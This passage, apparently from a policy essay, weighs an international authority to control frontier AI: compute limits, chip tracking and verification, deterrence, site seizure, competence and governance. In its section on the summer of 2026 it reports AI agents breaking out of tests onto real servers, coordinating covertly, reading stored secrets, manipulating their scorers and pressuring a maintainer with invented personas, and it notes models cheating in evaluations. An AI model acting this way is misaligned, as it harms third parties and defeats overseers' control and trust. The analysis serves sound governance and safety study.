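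An annual review might be too slow even if everyone agreed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, it halves every three months. The authority could lower its limit on a fixed schedule, but it would have to guess the rate, and MIRI's range for the coming year is 2-fold to 200-fold. Guessing too low would allow dangerous training runs, while guessing too high would outlaw harmless ones.

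Better monitoring would help a little. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time in simulations without any acceleration. An authority that tightened its limit at every alarm would often do so when progress had not accelerated.

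It might do so anyway. People would blame the authority if a model just below the limit caused a catastrophe, but few would notice the useful research prevented by a limit that was too low. The authority's staff could keep widening the monopoly without wanting power, because each reduction in the limit looked cautious. Raising the limit again would be harder. Miotti would let the agency raise it on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, but the agency would be judging its own work.

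In the example, the limit would have to fall below 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the middle rate. That is close to the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the authority would be taking over work that many universities and smaller companies could otherwise do. At the fastest rate, the authority would have to either control any group of eight chips, which would come close to the total monopoly that the 1946 consultants rejected, or give up its monopoly on the dangerous capability.

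## How would the authority detect and stop violations?

An authority could probably find a large secret AI project if it tracked nearly all the world's advanced chips. It would be much less able to stop a violation by the United States or China, because no international body can force a nuclear-armed state to comply.

A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so they can work on one job. Under the 1946 "red light" rule, any large cluster outside the authority would be a violation, even if its owner said it was for weather forecasting.

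This works best if the authority holds most of the frontier compute, as the IOCCR would. Under MAGIC or Forethought's project, companies would keep their chips, and most large clusters would be lawful. Finding 32,000 chips, enough for the training run in the earlier example, would then be little evidence of a violation, just as finding a uranium mine would be if such mines were lawful. Inspectors would also have less time to investigate, because it takes a long time to get from mining uranium to building a bomb, while a data centre running models for customers can switch to training a forbidden one within hours.

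Registration restores part of the rule. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A company could own a large cluster only if it declared it, so an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was used for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid". A secret data centre would be such a signal, but a the wrong program running in a declared data centre would not, because only a technical audit could reveal it.

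The authority would therefore have to find undeclared chips and check how people used the declared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, while others require access for inspectors or an agreement about hardware.

### Finding undeclared chips

New chips are the easiest to track. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and require every later owner to report a sale or a move. This needs no new technology, but officials would also have to trace the millions of chips already sold.

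American export controls suggest how such tracking can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Even the low figure is nine times the 32,000 chips in the example. Trade records also have gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

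FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes a loophole that let Chinese firms obtain restricted chips without smugglers, through subsidiaries in other countries. New guidance from the US Commerce Department lets companies that bought such equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice.

An authority would have an advantage over American customs officers, because governments that had signed the treaty would be expected to report their chips and punish smugglers. But if a government is itself the violator, the authority would have to count its chips from outside, and such counts can be very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

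The most detailed estimates of what could stay hidden come from AI 2040, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and supplements to the scenario cover verification and covert projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the chip companies' customer records would lead to the others. The remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

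A government could also start hiding chips before it signed. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the supplement's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% range and assumes the Americans are competent too. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was 1.5 million, although the reader and one of the supplement's authors disagreed about whether this already allowed for detection. Members of the supplement's team say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

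How much a hidden 1% of chips matters depends on what happens to the other 99%. Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the case for Plan A, including the claim that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible when lawful developers keep adding compute, but MAGIC would hold everyone else back, possibly for years, which would give a hidden project time to get ahead. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors concedes that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give more under a long global ban. Hidden chips do wear out, though, and a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. A commenter in the same discussion thinks most break after about five years.

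Satellites and power records can help find the largest sites today, and governments can use satellites without anyone's permission. Smaller sites are harder to pick out. At the average power use of AI chips in early 2026, 32,000 chips would draw a little over 20 megawatts, which is similar to many factories. The 150 chips that might be enough after three years of better methods would draw about 100 kilowatts, no more than an office building might use. Satellite photographs also can't show who is using a data centre or what they are using it for.

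A violator could also spread training over several sites. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described in *Import AI 398* how research at Google DeepMind made such training use the connections between sites 100 times more efficiently. Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres. But scattered sites still need chips, so tracking chips is probably a better main method than looking for buildings.

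People have exposed secret weapons programmes that official monitoring missed. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. An authority could interview them, notice if several disappeared from public view, and protect anyone who reported a violation.

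Intelligence and whistleblowing need no new technology, but nobody can know in advance how often they will work. They may become less reliable as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer who might talk. The authority would also have to rely on governments for most of its intelligence. A government might keep a tip to itself to protect a source, or accuse a rival on thin evidence.

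### Checking the declared chips

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare them with the register. Arms control offers precedents for such access. Under START I, a treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, inspectors stayed at certain plants around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any member state.

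But counting the chips doesn't show what they are doing. Inspectors would have to see the work itself, which could include trade secrets and military plans. The United States once rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might have exposed proprietary information.

Engineers are trying to make the work checkable without revealing it. Some checks would be built into the chips. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it was by using a secret key to answer a signal. Some chips already have similar features for ordinary computer security. However, anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and China has little reason to trust a security feature designed by an American company. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, then move to tamper-resistant on-chip checks as those became available.

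Other devices would sit outside the chips, where both sides could examine them more easily. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The operator keeps the data, and an auditor can later choose a stretch of traffic and demand the original. If it matches the hash, it goes to a facility designed to check the work without exposing it.

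The facility might repeat part of the calculation to check whether the declared program gives the recorded result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which neither country has to trust the other's chips. Powerful computers would repeat the calculations, while separate, much simpler devices would do the hashing and comparing. Each country could then concentrate on securing the simple devices. The evidence would be examined on machines with no outside connection.

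This technology is still at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes its own pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed where the start-up Lucid Computing studies how well such devices withstand attack. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers mostly agree on a minimum version, which uses devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology will take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the technology would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

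Many of these forecasts come from people who build, fund or advocate the technology, and a pilot on one rack is weak evidence that it would work against a major government trying to defeat it. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, also finds workable approaches. It finds verification less promising for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because governments would strongly resist detailed checks on them.

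### How much detection is enough?

The authority wouldn't have to catch every violator if the risk of getting caught deterred most potential violators. Suppose it has a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project, and that discovery ends the project before it produces anything useful. A one-year project would then have a 70% chance of escaping detection. A three-year project would have to escape detection every year, so its chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

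A government that compares only expected gains and losses will comply if the penalty times the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain times the chance of escaping detection. For the one-year project, the penalty must be more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, times the gain. For the three-year project, it only has to be more than 0.52 times the gain. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Length of the project | Chance of escaping | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed if violators who are caught go unpunished half the time |
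|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 92% | 10.9 | 21.8 |
| One year | 70% | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Three years | 34% | 0.52 | 1.04 |

Short projects are much harder to deter. A government that already had 32,000 hidden chips could finish the training run in the earlier example in 90 days, and the penalty would have to be almost eleven times the gain to deter it. Better training methods also shorten projects, so deterrence would weaken as AI research advanced. The authority could counter this by making chips slow and difficult to collect, because each extra month of preparation gives it another chance to discover the project.

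Nobody knows whether a 30% chance of detection per year is realistic. A commenter on AI 2040 thought espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project, but didn't say how long that would take. At 30% a year, the cumulative chance of detection would reach 70% in about three and a half years.

The gain is even harder to estimate. If a government expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, there may be no penalty 2.33 times as large as the gain. If it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, it has nothing to gain and doesn't need deterring. The same commenter argued that if the world were willing to sign a strict agreement, the United States and China would both be too afraid of AI to try a covert project. Another replied that each could still gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit. On that view, fear would lead them to agree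 on a lower limit, but they would still have a reason to cheat.

### From withheld chips to force

Baruch wanted swift punishment that no veto could block, but existing inspectorates have little power to punish. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions or military action. An authority with a monopoly would have more power of its own, because it would control things that countries wanted.

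The authority could begin by withholding new chips and the equipment to make them. If it controlled the factories, it could do this without anyone's permission. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, and a country with its own chip industry might not need deliveries. ChinaTalk estimates that most of China's compute comes from domestic companies or from chips abroad that Chinese users use over the internet. Foreign data centres could cut off the remote users within a day, but the domestic chips would keep working.

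The authority could often stop a company by cancelling its data centre's registration and asking the national police to shut the site down. But if the government were behind the project, the police would probably be protecting the site.

Sanctions can put pressure on a government, but they are slow. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2015 agreement to limit it. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran continued to comply at first, then gradually stopped keeping some of its commitments. A secret AI project might need only a year. Sanctions would be more likely to work if the treaty made them automatic, so governments didn't have to negotiate them while the project continued. Even then, sanctions on the United States or China would be very expensive for the countries imposing them.

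The last resort is force. Scher and colleagues would allow members to go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project, but they don't specify how. Members might bomb a data centre in a small country, but it is hard to see who would do this to the United States, China or Russia. The authority would have no army able to fight them, and each could veto a Security Council resolution. Another nuclear power could attack on its own, but it would risk nuclear war, and it might have misjudged what the data centre was for.

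It is hard to punish a country even for refusing inspections. Russia halted inspections under New START, a later nuclear arms treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but it became harder to check that they did.

Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, and some people would make it the main deterrent instead of creating an authority. It might also be effective. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report on American data centres, which get many critical parts mostly or entirely from China. Some of these parts have waiting lists of several years, so an attack on the right one could stop a data centre for months. The authority's own data centres would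 have the same weakness.

In practice, the authority could punish weak countries but could act against the strongest only with their consent. Its main influence over the United States and China would come from giving each reliable evidence about the other, and they would have to decide what to do with it. Smaller countries could fairly complain that only they faced a real threat of force.

### If a host country seized an AI site

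The authority's own sites would create a danger that an inspectorate doesn't. A country that seized an AI site might be able to use the model the same day, because the model would already be trained and the chips to run it would be in the same building. The country would still have to keep the power on and persuade or force a few of the staff to help. For nuclear plants, the 1946 consultants expected a year or more to pass between a seizure and a useful number of bombs.

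The host might not need to seize anything, because an insider could copy the weights. The other members might not find out until somebody used the copy.

The 1946 remedy for seizure was strategic balance. If the United States and China hosted similar sites with the same models and one openly seized the site on its soil, the other could respond by doing the same. But the balance would have to be much closer than in 1946, because a government with a lead of a few weeks could use the model to develop a better one. Even a perfect balance wouldn't preserve the authority's monopoly, because after both seizures two governments would have dangerous AI and a reason to race.

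They would also have a lot of chips to race with. Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for this reason, calling the extra compute it would build up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly redirect those chips to the research it had held back.

Split custody would protect the weights rather than the building. Forethought's version covers only stored weights, but the authority could also divide a running model between countries, so that no host had all the weights. The sites would have to exchange data for every word the model produced, so the model would run more slowly and depend on the connection between sites. Those drawbacks might be acceptable for a few especially dangerous models.

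Remote disabling would make a seized site less useful. Under Plan A, the United States and China would hold kill switches for each other's new data centres. Each might also have to build data centres in a third country within its rival's reach, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China. If the deal broke down, the rival could destroy the machines without attacking their owner's territory. AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

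The chips would have to stop by themselves unless they regularly received new permission to run, because the host could block a shutdown signal by cutting the cable. The host might eventually find a way around this, but the other members would have some time to respond. However, a hacker could also trigger a shutdown, or a government could threaten one during an unrelated dispute, and hospitals and banks might depend on the chips.

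Remote disabling also would not stop anyone from running weights already copied to unregistered chips. A few hundred thousand hidden chips could run a great many copies of a model, so the authority would need split custody and good chip tracking as well.

An AI authority could also adapt the 1946 rule of small stockpiles by keeping its most dangerous models encrypted and switched off except during tests, and using weaker models for everyday work. This would suit MAGIC but would be harder for the IOCCR, whose members would expect to use its models every day.

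## Would the authority be competent?

An authority could probably hire people who know how to build frontier AI, especially if it took over an existing company. It is much less clear that those people could contain what they built. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own using software tools, and the agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI's staff are about as expert as any authority's are likely to be.

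### The 1946 case for a guardian that builds

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed that the people who guarded atomic energy should develop it too. It argued that because the technology was changing, new dangers would keep appearing, and only people who worked at the front of the field would recognise them. An agency that only policed others would fall behind "within a very short period of time", and would then miss new ways of evading the rules and the early signs of a weapons programme.

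The consultants also thought a policing agency could not solve this by hiring better people, because good scientists wouldn't join it or wouldn't stay. So the agency had to design reactors and search for ore itself, to learn what it needed to know and to give its scientists a reason to stay.

Like their other objections to inspection, this was a prediction, and they offered little evidence for it.

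### Building dangerous AI in order to recognise it

If the argument holds for AI, an authority would have to build dangerous systems to be able to recognize them. Before training a model, developers can't reliably predict everything it will be able to do, and they often discover abilities only by testing it afterward.

An obvious objection is that testing dangerous AI recreates the danger, because an AI agent can take harmful actions during the test meant to show whether it is dangerous. Bombs carry less of this risk, since a physicist can study a bomb's design without making one, and a finished bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off.

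Defenders of a monopoly reply that one careful developer is safer than several racing ones. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. An authority that replaced all five and was only as careful as one of them would cut the risk to 2%. Its annual risk could be almost five times that of a single company before it exceeded the combined risk of the five.

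The numbers are illustrative, and assuming that the risks are independent favors the case for the authority. The companies train their models in similar ways, so they may make the same mistakes. If one shared flaw would cause all five to lose control, the risk is 2% whether there are five companies or one, and the authority helps only if it is more careful. It also has to replace the companies, because if they continue in secret, it only adds a sixth developer.

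However, the authority might not need to build the most powerful AI it could. The consultants' argument is about keeping up with others, and if the monopoly works, nobody else is far ahead. The authority mainly needs to know what a violator could make with a few hundred hidden chips. It could find out by training models just below its own compute limit with the best methods available. If one turned out dangerous, the limit would be too high. This would add less risk than building at the frontier, since outsiders could lawfully build the same models. MAGIC and Forethought's project would go further, but mostly because their designers want the benefits of advanced AI.

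### The UK institute that tests without building

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is a good test of the 1946 argument because it evaluates frontier models but doesn't make them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. If the consultants were right, AISI should have had trouble hiring and then fallen behind.

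AISI hired well in its first few months. By February 2024, it reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 new researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. But many such people learned their skills at the companies AISI now tests. If an authority ended frontier work at those companies, future inspectors would have to learn those skills elsewhere, and the authority itself might be the only place where they could.

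AISI has also kept up reasonably well with the most advanced models. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so an authority would have had less time to act on a new danger before anyone could download a model that posed it. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

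AISI's forecasts have been less successful. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded the faster trend. OpenAI and Anthropic might have predicted this better, since they knew what they were training, but AISI noticed the change soon after it happened.

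Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An authority with its own data centres would have an advantage in running such tests.

AISI's biggest weakness is that it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says no developer had done this with a major model before, though AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. AISI's director later wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

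Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official defending the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies".

Britain regained access in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, still under voluntary agreements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that no arrangement was certain to last when a country was "reliant on someone else's technology". He had declined in August to rule out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

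So AISI has lacked legal power more than expertise. An authority would have the power to test its own models, but a treaty could also give an inspectorate the power to test everyone's. The consultants were too pessimistic about whether able people would join a body that only checks others, at least in a field as interesting as AI. AISI is only a few years old, so its record is weaker evidence of whether such people will stay.

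### The summer of 2026

The most serious failure of containment so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while trying to do well on the test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI that may be untrustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Cotra explained in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept working together even after they had found the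 answers to the test, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

OpenAI's own findings, published the same day, are if anything more worrying for a future authority, because OpenAI had several warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in about late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board but decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents later ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

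The consultants argued that the people who build a technology should be the first to recognise its dangers. OpenAI's staff saw the danger first but did not understand how serious it was.

AISI did no better that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cyber challenge with several models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

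AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a closed test environment. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The consultants expected a policing agency to fail this way. But OpenAI builds the models and still underestimated them, so building them isn't enough to prevent the mistake.

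Building a model does make it easier to explain what went wrong with it. OpenAI found that some agents had learned during training to get around their assigned tools when the tools weren't working, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Testers who saw only the finished model could not have known this, but they might have found out if OpenAI had shown them its training records. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would need extensive access to the developer's records but wouldn't have to train a frontier model themselves.

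But they would need AI's help. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to examine in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the attack. Cotra didn't think it had deceived them but said there was no way to confirm this. An authority would face the same difficulty whenever it investigated its own models. It could use an older, weaker model that it had more reason to trust, but that model might miss things.

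MAGIC would keep its computers entirely offline, which would have prevented the attacks that AISI's agents attempted. But OpenAI also tried to keep its agents offline, and they found a way out. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

A monopoly might help most with containment. A company that pauses for a year to improve it may lose its lead to a competitor. An authority with no lawful competitors could refuse to train a more capable model until it could contain the current one. Its staff could do this without being better than OpenAI's, as long as they were willing to wait.

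### CERN and ITER

Even a patient authority would have to manage an enormous technical project on behalf of governments that don't trust one another. The best evidence on whether international bodies can do this comes from physics. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it later built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that fusing hydrogen atoms could be a practical source of energy.

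| | LHC | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | CERN's member states, with help from other countries | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| Formal start | CERN approved it in 1994 | Members signed the agreement in 2006 |
| Planned opening | 2005 | 2016 |
| Actual or expected opening | First beam in 2008, collisions from late 2009 | Research from 2034, full fusion fuel from 2039 |
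| Cost | 2.6 billion Swiss francs at approval, plus an overrun of about 480 million by 2001 | About €5 billion at first, now more than €20 billion |

The LHC opened about four years late, and an electrical fault shut it down nine days after the first beam. But in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, the particle it was mainly built to find. ITER is running about 18 years late, according to the timetable its managers announced in 2024.

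The way members contribute explains some of the difference. CERN's members mostly pay in cash, according to national income, and CERN's own engineers have a great deal of control over what it builds. ITER's members mostly contribute parts, because each wanted its industry to learn how to make them. Several countries may make sections of the same component, which have to fit together in France. In 2022 ITER's managers announced defects in the reactor vessel and some of its cooling pipes that would take years to repair. The pandemic also caused delays, and fusion at this scale is new, so a single country building the reactor might have been late too.

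An AI authority should therefore collect money from its members and let one engineering staff spend it. This doesn't rule out a strategic balance, because identical data centres in several countries are much simpler than one machine with parts from all of them. Splitting a running model's weights between countries would be more like ITER, because every site would have to work for the model to run.

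Construction may be less of a problem for AI than for physics. Companies often finish a data centre within a year or two, and the authority could buy existing ones. Funding would be harder. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. MacAskill expects a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade, which is as much as CERN would spend in several centuries at that rate.

Politically, ITER is the closer precedent, because the United States, China and Russia are all members and have kept cooperating on it even when relations between them were very bad. But neither project has to keep its main results secret from its own members, since no country expects the discovery of the Higgs boson to help it dominate the others. A delay at ITER is also unlikely to give someone else time to build a fusion reactor that threatens the world.

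### Pay, nationality and speed

The UN sets its professional salaries by comparison with the US federal civil service. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. An authority that paid UN salaries could not compete with that, although its founders could agree to pay more. Forethought's project would avoid the problem by hiring whole companies.

A successful monopoly would also make it easier to hire researchers. If frontier research were illegal everywhere else, companies would have no reason to bid so much for frontier researchers, and anyone who wanted to do the work would have to apply to the authority. The 1946 argument about interesting work is therefore stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy, because the atomic scientists could have gone on doing most of their research at universities. MacAskill thinks an international project would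 also attract foreign researchers who might not want to help the United States dominate AI. But MAGIC would monitor its employees' private lives, and some people would rather work on safe AI for a company than accept that.

Nationality is harder to deal with. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 gives "much weight" to recruiting staff from many countries, partly so that governments would feel close to the Authority. The UN Charter puts competence first and wide geographical recruitment second. In practice, governments bargain over jobs. When Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005, it was promised about a fifth of the research posts for roughly a tenth of the cost. The first director-general was Kaname Ikeda, Japan's ambassador to Croatia and a nuclear engineer by training.

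Strict quotas would probably do more damage in AI because so much of the expertise is in the United States and China. The authority could apply quotas only to administrators and auditors and choose its researchers purely on ability. But then the people closest to the most dangerous models would come mainly from those two countries, and the other members would have good reason to want their own nationals among them.

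The authority would also have to act quickly. When a security alert reached AISI's staff on 28 July, they ended every run of the evaluation within an hour, although the agents had been misbehaving since the 25th. By contrast, ITER's members took about 18 months to choose between the French and Japanese sites. The authority could not wait for a council of governments to vote while agents were attacking somebody's servers. Its staff would need the power to stop any system immediately, and the council could decide later whether to restart it.

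Slow decisions would do the most harm before the monopoly began, while companies were still competing. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold during a two-year delay. Even at the earlier estimate of eight months, it would grow eightfold. An authority that opened two years late could have security plans designed for much weaker AI.

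### Losing rival approaches

When several developers build models, researchers can compare them. In AISI's July incident, the unauthorised actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 but only one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Still, it gives researchers a reason to look for differences in how the two companies trained their models. If one authority had built everything, it might have repeated the same mistake in every model and had no other developer's models to compare them with.

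A monopoly could create some of this variety internally. At the LHC, two separate teams built the main detectors, ATLAS and CMS, so that each could check the other's results, and both found the Higgs boson. The American wartime bomb programme pursued several ways of separating uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. An authority could likewise give two teams their own staff and computers and let them try different ways of making AI safe.

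Both teams would still depend on the same management, which could shut down the one whose approach it liked less. The authority would also have twice as many dangerous models to contain.

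## What would keep the authority acting for everyone?

Because no single rule would keep the authority acting for everyone, its founders would do best to divide control of the votes, money, model weights and off-switches among people who have reasons to watch one another. That would probably work fairly well if the authority drifted from its purpose over several years, but it would work less well against a few insiders who took over its AI in a week.

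### From the public to the machines

Ordinary people would influence the authority only through a long chain of delegation. Citizens give power to governments, governments appoint a governing board, the board hires staff, and the staff hand more and more of their work to AI systems. At each step, somebody acts for others who know less about what is going on.

The chain of accountability from citizens through their governments to the authority is weak, because many governments don't answer to their citizens and votes in international bodies are rarely proportional to population. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, for example, would give 52% of the votes to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

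A host country or main funder could also capture the board. The host controls visas, electricity and police, so it can put pressure on the authority without seizing anything. A funder can threaten to stop paying. The United States provided about 22% of UNESCO's budget until 2011, when it stopped because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO kept its new member but had to cut jobs and programmes. An AI authority could protect itself from such threats by selling access to its models, but then its members would also lose some control over it.

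The board would depend on the staff for information. Many of the researchers would have joined because they wanted to build frontier AI, and they would report the test results that the board used to decide whether their work could continue. A small group of them might also use the authority's AI to take power for themselves. The AI systems might also have aims that nobody at the authority intended.

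### One agency with two jobs

The 1946 Authority was supposed to promote atomic energy and protect the world from it. That same year, Congress gave a similar combination of jobs to a new national agency, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was separate from the UN commission with a similar name. The AEC took over the wartime plants and laboratories. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the design of the international Authority.

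Lilienthal wanted to put peaceful uses first, but in 1948 Truman told him that the AEC's main job was to make atomic weapons. The following year Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, who chaired the AEC's scientific advisers, opposed building a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it anyway in January 1950, and Lilienthal left the next month. Both men had helped design the 1946 Authority, yet they could not hold even a national agency to the purpose they preferred, because the government that funded it wanted weapons.

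The AEC also neglected safety. In 1949 it released radioactive iodine and xenon near Hanford in an operation called Green Run, which contaminated about 2,000 square kilometres, including three small towns. The AEC was the only legal buyer of American uranium until 1966, but the government claimed it had no duty to regulate the miners' safety because it didn't run the mines. A congressional report in 1995 concluded that the government had failed to require ventilation or properly warn the miners about the hazard.

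In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate it. Stricter rules would have slowed the growth the AEC was supposed to promote, and by the 1960s critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak. In 1973 the AEC still predicted that the country would need 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the AEC's two jobs, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

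An AI authority would have the same conflict. Its researchers might need to work on dangerous AI to recognise it, but that work would give them reasons to push ahead. Their careers would depend on it, they would have very expensive equipment to use, and member states would be waiting for the medicines or profits they had been promised. In Forethought's project, governments would vote on when to release a model while holding shares that paid more if the model sold well.

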